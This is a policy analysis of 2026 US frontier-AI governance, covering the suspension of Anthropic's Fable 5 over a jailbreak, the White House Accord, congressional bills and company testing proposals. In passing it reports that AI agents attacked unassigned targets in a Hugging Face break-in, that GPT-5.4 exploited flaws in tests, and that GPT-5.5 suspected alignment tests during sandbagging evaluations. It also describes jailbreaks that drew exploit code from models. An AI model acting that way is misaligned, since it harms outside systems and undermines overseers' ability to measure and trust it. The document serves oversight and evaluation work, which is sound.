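Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

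The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a working "cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. CFR mentions other explanations, including a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access without the White House's permission.

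Anthropic responded by comparing Fable 5 with other models. The jailbreak had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the order did not keep the ability from foreigners, who could get it from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the comparison.

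The two sides were partly arguing about measurement. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily someone could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on added ability. An agreed scale would have let officials and the company argue about the same quantities, though it would not have settled whether to withdraw the model.

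The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company published no numbers from CAISI's tests, so outsiders cannot check this verdict.

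The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to a model before. Customers of an online model never receive its weights, so a control on the weights would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. Rozenshtein thinks one could argue that dangerous outputs count as controlled technology, but finds it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. Harvard Law Review also calls the export rules "a strained fit". Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so no court ruled on its case.

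### Is this licensing?

OpenAI also restricted a release at the government's request. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, rather than to everyone as planned. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July.

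Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Conner made the case at length in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in Lawfare in October (*The Many Open Questions*). In Conner's view, no single step amounts to licensing, but officials now set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets early access and influence when the model is released to the public. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers have to treat a request as close to an order.

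A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The disclaimer in the June order only prevents anyone from reading that section as a source of licensing power. It does not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers over exports.

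Conner's case rests on two releases, only one of which involved compulsion. OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch anyway. The comparison with licensing is still fair, although the arrangement lacks an ordinary licence's published criteria, deadline for a decision and right of appeal. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but this did not protect the company three days after launch.

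Most of these critics would keep the power but limit it. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and asks Congress to permit temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and court review. Rozenshtein wants a statute with clear standards, and Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

### Users and governments abroad

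The June order targeted foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate the two groups. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that information, the company could obey a similar order by cutting off foreigners alone, and the government would face much less pressure at home to reverse the order.

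Organisations in the United States were also the first to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it to its international partners. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the damage to its business. But a foreign hospital or ministry that depends on an American model has no obvious way to object, and may get no warning. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summed up the message to other countries as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The administration's plan to set norms by exporting American systems depends on persuading those countries that they can safely build on them.

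Foreign governments had no formal part in the decision either. UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet the order, as Anthropic described it, covered "any foreign national", which would include British government testers. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an institute such as UK AISI would have to wait for a model's release or rely on American results that it may not be allowed to see.

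This is in tension with Kratsios's argument that the people who make rules should answer to a national public. American officials answer to American voters, but those voters cannot read the framework. The people in Canada or Britain who lost access had no vote, and the US government objects to international bodies for the same reason.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign the accord.

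The Accord describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
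- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

This goes further than the June order in some ways. It covers biology and chemistry as well as cyberattacks, and applies during training, when several of the year's accidents happened. But the companies wrote only that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written for Homeland Security News Wire by a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, says a government lawyer would strike out both "believe" and "should" because nobody could ever prove them false. A company that hires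 no auditor can still believe that it should. The companies use the firmer word "will" only near the end, where they promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

CFIUS can require a company to accept conditions before approving a deal. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, and the former official proposes judging the Accord by the same criteria.

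The Accord is strongest on effectiveness, because outside audits and board oversight could catch problems that a hurried development team misses. But it sets no capability threshold, requires no specific test and defines no result that obliges a company to stop, so two companies could comply fully while tolerating very different risks. On verification, an external auditor is better than a company's own word, but the auditor reports to the board, and outsiders learn only what the company chooses to release. Monitoring would require someone outside the companies to receive regular reports, and the Accord's four layers don't give any government agency that job. The Accord fails on enforcement because it has no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing".

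A public promise can have legal force even without a penalty clause. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against companies that broke their published privacy policies. If a developer falsely advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) names the FTC among the authorities investigating AI companies more aggressively.

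The reply works better for companies' later statements than for the Accord itself. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is hard to show of an opinion about what companies should do. The commission also usually acts after the event, and a first violation generally leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks the order. That may be adequate for a false advertisement, but it is a poor remedy for harm already done, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computer systems.

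The promise to meet and set standards carries a legal risk, because competitors who agree on how to develop their products can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The signatories disagree with the White House about how much the Accord settles. Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

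### The task force and the bills in Congress

The Accord allows for its measures to become law "over time". On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and imposed the June controls.

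Congress has been working on binding rules since before the Accord. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes duties much firmer than anything in the Accord. Developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. They would also have to publish the results of their risk assessments before each release, and could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would establish CAISI in law and give it $300 million over three years.

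The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Its safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and undergo checks by independent verification organisations. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven related bills had passed the House science committee by September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, and Obernolte hoped it would hold a hearing in November.

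The main dispute is over state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, displacing laws such as California's. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

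Other proposals are narrower. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Conner cites the AI Kill Switch Act as another early attempt to deal with frontier risks. None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the chances of a stricter bill, though such a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

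## Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing and common global tests

In June 2026, soon after President Trump's order left early government access to models voluntary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make testing compulsory. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outsiders test the most capable models and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. In September Amodei added a plan to slow AI development and brought part of the programme to the UN Security Council.

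### The law Amodei wants

Anthropic had decided to press for transparency first, and in 2025 it supported laws such as California's Senate Bill 53. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and Amodei feared that an early law would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He changed his mind because the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview showed that a model could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

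The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei's essay proposes a threshold of computing power but gives no figure. The fuller framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

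The financial conditions exempt start-ups, but they would also exempt a company that earned $200 million, spent $600 million on research and built a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a rule based on training alone can quickly go out of date. They would instead regulate large developers as companies. Anthropic's rule partly does this, since it depends on a company's size as well as its computing power.

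Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer would first test its own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. At least one independent evaluator would then see the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk. The evaluator could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would let private evaluators take over only gradually, and the government would keep the authority to act when they fail.

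Anthropic worries that developers will look for a lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. But neither the essay nor the framework specifies the number of attempts, the computing budget or the score that counts as dangerous, so two good evaluators could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### When the government could block a model

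Anthropic offers several designs for the blocking power. In the main one, an agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

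To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, or they could give developers a fast appeal. Either measure would have helped Anthropic that same month, when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Another option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator found a model acceptable but government testers disagreed, the agency could block the model only if it could show that the evaluation was defective. This would protect developers from a hostile administration, but it would make public safety depend on private evaluators in a field that Anthropic describes as young.

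### How far the aircraft comparison goes

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, and takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the template for a regulator. The comparison with aircraft is a good argument for compulsory testing, because neither airline passengers nor AI users can inspect what they are using, and failures can harm people who aren't using it. A plane crash can kill people on the ground, and the Hugging Face break-in harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's test.

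The June framework is looser than aircraft certification, though. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, whereas the framework does not require every new model to wait for approval. It is closer to the American system for cars, in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall.

The biggest weakness in the comparison with aircraft is that AI models are less well understood. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how cracks grow, and they test a wing at one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, but nobody knows the equivalent load for a model.

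If evaluators make 1,000 independent attempts to get past a model's safeguards and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. If attackers made 100,000 similar attempts, up to about 300 might succeed.

Aircraft engineers calculate much smaller probabilities by combining the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flights, both fail on the same flight about once in 10 billion. Multiplying failure rates is less reliable for layers of AI safeguards, because a prompt that gets past one filter may also get past the next, and attackers look for such prompts.

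In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that research alone could take decades to make AI risk assessment mature, and proposed that companies adopt rough commitments early and revise them often. Amodei draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's safety framework, arguing that a rigid list of requirements can direct 95% of compliance effort to things that matter little and still miss some of the largest risks. A company can correct its own policy quickly, but Congress is slow to amend a statute. The case for requiring outside evaluation by law and letting an agency update the tests is therefore much stronger than the case for writing a pass mark into the law.

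Amodei acknowledges that the comparison may stop working, perhaps relatively soon, if the most powerful systems become more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons. Regulators can ground a fleet of aircraft after a crash, but a mistaken approval of a model could be permanent because they cannot recall its weights once other people have copied them.

### Slowing the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown many agents attacking targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of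 geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast. The objection is fair, but the break-in alone is enough to justify outside testing.

The plan has three steps, which Amodei does not insist on taking in order:

1. Developers give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
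2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The June proposal focused mainly on models that developers had released or were using internally. Permanent evaluators would close this gap by monitoring training too.

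Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that bank examiners work for the supervisor, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators and keeps a narrow right to redact what they publish.

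Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as an example, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and these ties are not evidence that it has softened a finding. The independence of Anthropic's other evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is harder to defend because Anthropic is reportedly paying the firm $1 billion over five years. In June Anthropic had suggested pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

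The second step could use checkpoints. In an example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that can exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate must meet agreed alignment requirements before its developer continues. Such a rule needs a common test because otherwise each company could decide for itself whether its model had reached the checkpoint.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and the government could block any of these steps. After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day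 version of this wait and has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January.

Some politicians consider even this too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that humans cannot control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The requests to the Security Council

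In his address to the Security Council on 23 September, Amodei asked governments to ban the use of AI to make biological weapons, set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and work out how to verify what models can do (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) adds that he also wanted international reporting of serious incidents. Kratsios responded for the United States by rejecting new global governance structures.

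Common tests are easier to imagine for misuse than for loss of control. Evaluators in two countries can run the same simulated cyberattack and compare how far a model gets. A test for loss of control has to measure what a model does without being asked, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Much of the proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is already law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from developing such weapons by any means and requires them to prevent others from doing so on their territory. But it has no inspectorate and imposes no specific duties on AI developers. A new agreement would add most if it required states to make developers test their models and maintain safeguards.

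Few of Amodei's proposals need a treaty:

| Proposal | Enough to begin | Needed to bind those who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | A contract between one developer and an evaluator | National law |
| Common tests | Agreement among developers or national testers | National law in each country |
| Power to block a release | National law | National law |
| Pace limits in democracies | Agreement among companies, with government support | National law in each country |
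| International incident reports | An understanding between governments | National reporting duties, plus a treaty if states want a binding duty to share |
| Ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | The 1972 convention and national criminal law | A treaty, for any new duties on states |
| Pace limits that include China | An agreement between governments | A treaty with verification |

This makes the programme less at odds with the US position than the exchange at the Council suggested. In June Amodei had proposed a coalition of democracies with compatible standards, "with each nation retaining full authority over its own affairs", and Kratsios also wants nations to keep that authority. Compulsory testing would still be hard to reconcile with the Carolina Principles.

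### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competitors?

Il Foglio describes the plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative expects compliance to crush newcomers, who have less money for it. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

The thresholds partly address this concern because they would exempt most start-ups. But permanent evaluators could be expensive even for a company large enough to be covered. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture averages $200 million a year, 40% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold. A law would not have to require spending on that scale, and a fund could pay the evaluators, with developers contributing in proportion to their revenue.

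Another reply, from The New Indian Express, is that a company rarely captures a government that is punishing it, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March. This is weak evidence, because a later Congress could still write a law that suits Anthropic. The article better answers David Sacks's argument that liability already gives developers a reason to be careful. The agents in July attacked outsiders rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers' choices would not have prevented the harm, and a court can award damages only afterwards. Amodei would keep liability alongside the new rules. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at who selects and pays the evaluators, but it does not change the risk that developers' tests pose to outsiders.

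### Would a slowdown help China?

Amodei shares this concern. He opposes a pause by democracies alone and wants to keep their lead "as large as possible", as TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him. The lead would let them slow down, and tighter controls on chips, model theft and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would protect it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had ten times China's computing power, giving it a lead of one to two years. It also estimated that safety rules would cost too little to matter.

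That holds for testing, which a developer can largely do while other work continues, but it is less certain for limits on pace. If each generation of models takes six months and a 90-day wait adds three, a rival that never waited would close a one-year lead in three years, or in four if the wait were 60 days. The real loss should be smaller, because Amodei would restrict only the use of the new model to improve its successor. Still, repeated delays add up, and his plan depends on export controls slowing China by at least as much.

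Those controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a complaint in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Amodei wanted to "exclude China" from global AI governance. Anthropic argues instead that safety talks are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead in computing. The New Indian Express cites a mathematical model of a two-player race in which the trailing side stops racing when it grows more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

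The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September suggests that China will discuss AI risks while American chip controls remain in force. A shared limit on AI's self-improvement would be much harder to agree. Amodei compares such a limit to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, but satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

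## OpenAI's proposal for linked national institutes and shared assessment criteria

OpenAI wants a government agency that must test the most capable models before release but, unlike the agency Anthropic wants, cannot block a dangerous one. OpenAI would link this agency to similar institutes abroad, which would share test methods and accept each other's evidence. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* connects three projects from May and June 2026: a blueprint for US law, a foundation that will write criteria for assessors, and a playbook on what evaluators should report.

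### The federal framework

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on early access. OpenAI asks Congress to use the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the starting point for a federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Companies would publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect their model weights and hire an independent auditor every year. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks, but states could still legislate on other matters, such as protecting children.

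CAISI would become a permanent institution. Once it had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

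OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 ten days later gave some support to its worry about a single gatekeeper, because officials acted within hours on disputed evidence. The deadline rule is harder to defend. If five developers each released a covered model every three months, and CAISI had the staff for only 15 evaluations a year, five of the year's 20 models could legally reach the public without a finished evaluation.

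In its blueprint, OpenAI had proposed that companies report serious incidents involving "deployed" models. This would not have covered the later break-in at Hugging Face in July, because the agents that attacked it were taking part in an internal test. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems a model breaks into during development or evaluation (Lehane, 2026).

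OpenAI also became more supportive of state action. In July, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. By September, the company was backing a California bill to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks, though it still preferred a federal requirement.

### Overriding state law before the tests exist

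Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the blueprint provision by provision in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan found that OpenAI had specified the override of state law "far more fully" than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. OpenAI doesn't define "severe risk", although several of the proposed duties depend on the term. There are also very few qualified auditors. Khan expects this groundwork to take years, whereas Congress could override California's law in a single vote. Developers might then face no working state or federal law for a time.

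OpenAI has a partial answer, because it proposes the override only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". Khan's comparison also somewhat overstates how detailed the override is, since OpenAI gives it little more than a sentence and does not define which state laws cover "the same frontier safety risks". The concern about timing still holds, because a framework can be legally in place long before CAISI can test anything. To address this, Congress could delay the override until CAISI has published its methods and certified enough assessors.

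Khan also worries that developers could influence what counts as dangerous, even under a neutral law, because CAISI would develop its testing methods with them and rely partly on measurements they supply. Khan wants CAISI to publish the methods and keep the final say over them.

Khan adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself instead of building a private industry of assessors whom the developers pay. That would probably be quicker. But in an international scheme, the same private firm could apply the same criteria in several countries, whose governments might hesitate to rely on a US agency's verdict about a US company.

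### What the Appia Foundation would add

Such assessors would need common criteria, which the Appia Foundation intends to write. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open source projects, launched Appia on 17 June under its Joint Development Foundation, which provides a legal structure for groups that write technical specifications. The 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm, but not Anthropic. Companies that use AI, such as Siemens, Ericsson and Mastercard, are also initial members, as are Nemko and Naaia, which work on assessment and compliance, and the insurer Armilla AI. OPAQUE (2026), which sells secure computing for AI, joined in July.

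Appia builds on standards from bodies such as ISO and IEC, which set requirements in general terms. Its specifications will have two layers. The first, Requirements and Guidance, covers what a company must do, and the second, Assessment Enablement, covers how an assessor checks whether the company has done it.

Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* illustrates the idea with a hiring tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to judge candidates, a third connects it to the employer's systems, and the employer configures it. Under Appia, each would provide evidence only about its own part. The model's developer would do so once, and the others could rely on that evidence. Appia calls this "evidence pass-through".

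The Appia Foundation describes its specifications as still in drafting, and it has not yet published a criterion that can be traced from a general principle to the evidence. As an invented example, suppose that a standard requires developers to assess whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack. A criterion might require at least ten attempts on a simulated corporate network, with the safeguards off and 100 million tokens per attempt. The evidence would be the logs, the scores and the exact settings. An assessor could check each of these, whereas the general requirement alone leaves almost everything to judgment.

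Pass-through should work well for facts that don't change when another company builds on a model, such as how the developer protects the weights. It is riskier for dangerous abilities, because a company that adds tools or memory may make the model more capable than it was in the developer's test. OpenAI itself wants evaluations for federal agencies to cover systems as deployed, not just the underlying model. Appia will therefore have to specify which changes are large enough to require a new test.

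Clubic mainly objects that Appia's members are writing rules they will have to follow. The specifications will be public, and Appia plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but the members draft the text in their working groups. Meeting the criteria would not automatically put a company in compliance with any law. Appia calls conformity "a technical result, not a legal status", so each government would still have to decide whether to accept it.

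### What evaluators should report

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe their tasks and state what claim each test supports, which may be about the most a model can do, how models compare or how well safeguards work. An evaluator comparing models should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, while one estimating the most a model can do should adapt the setup to that model. Stating the claim keeps readers from mistaking a result from an adapted setup for a standard one.

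Evaluation reports should give the model's reasoning setting, tools, safeguards and harness as well as its name, because the name alone does not identify the system tested. The harness is the software that supplies prompts, manages memory and retries failed steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed better on simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model kept the important context. If only one of two evaluators used such a harness, their scores could differ because of the software, and readers could see this only if both evaluators described their harnesses.

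To test GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse, UK AISI used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a harness that reused a jailbreak throughout a conversation. The jailbreak worked across the malicious requests that OpenAI had supplied. An evaluator who tried only simple prompts might have judged the same safeguards strong. Both findings could be accurate, since UK AISI tested protection against a skilled attacker rather than a casual one. Readers can see that difference if each report states its elicitation methods.

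**Resources.** Reports should give the tokens, attempts, time and money that the evaluator allowed. In one set of UK AISI tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success where evaluators can measure repeated attempts:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

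If a model succeeds on 8% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $625 on average. If another model succeeds on 40% of attempts at $1,000 each, a success costs $2,500 on average. The second model succeeds five times as often, but an attacker using the first pays a quarter as much per success. This comparison matters most when failed attempts do not alert the defenders.

Evaluators should check whether a model cheated, refused tasks, had already seen the answers or deliberately underperformed, and whether any tasks were impossible to solve. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Two evaluators' estimates from the same runs could therefore differ by a factor of about two if only one evaluator discounted those successes.

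The evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by suggesting to it that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. However, in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Reporting only the scores would make the results look more reassuring than reporting both findings.

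Disclosing these items makes reports easier to compare, but it doesn't make the tests the same. Two evaluators could disclose everything and still use different budgets, so readers would know why the scores might differ but not which model was more dangerous. OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least one test of each of its models through Codex to give those models a common baseline.

The playbook does not specify how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is central to loss of control. OpenAI also lets evaluators withhold details for security or confidentiality, so an outsider may lack a setting needed to explain a result. National institutes have begun similar work through their existing network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for third-party evaluators.

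### What Altman asked of the Security Council

Sam Altman changed his proposal for an international AI body during 2026. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that in New Delhi in February he proposed a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, he instead proposed a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

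At the Security Council on 23 September, Altman asked for international AI standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He argued that competing countries that don't always like each other have cooperated over powerful technologies before. Two days later, Trump and Xi announced their incident channel, which partly meets his request for secure channels but connects only the two governments.

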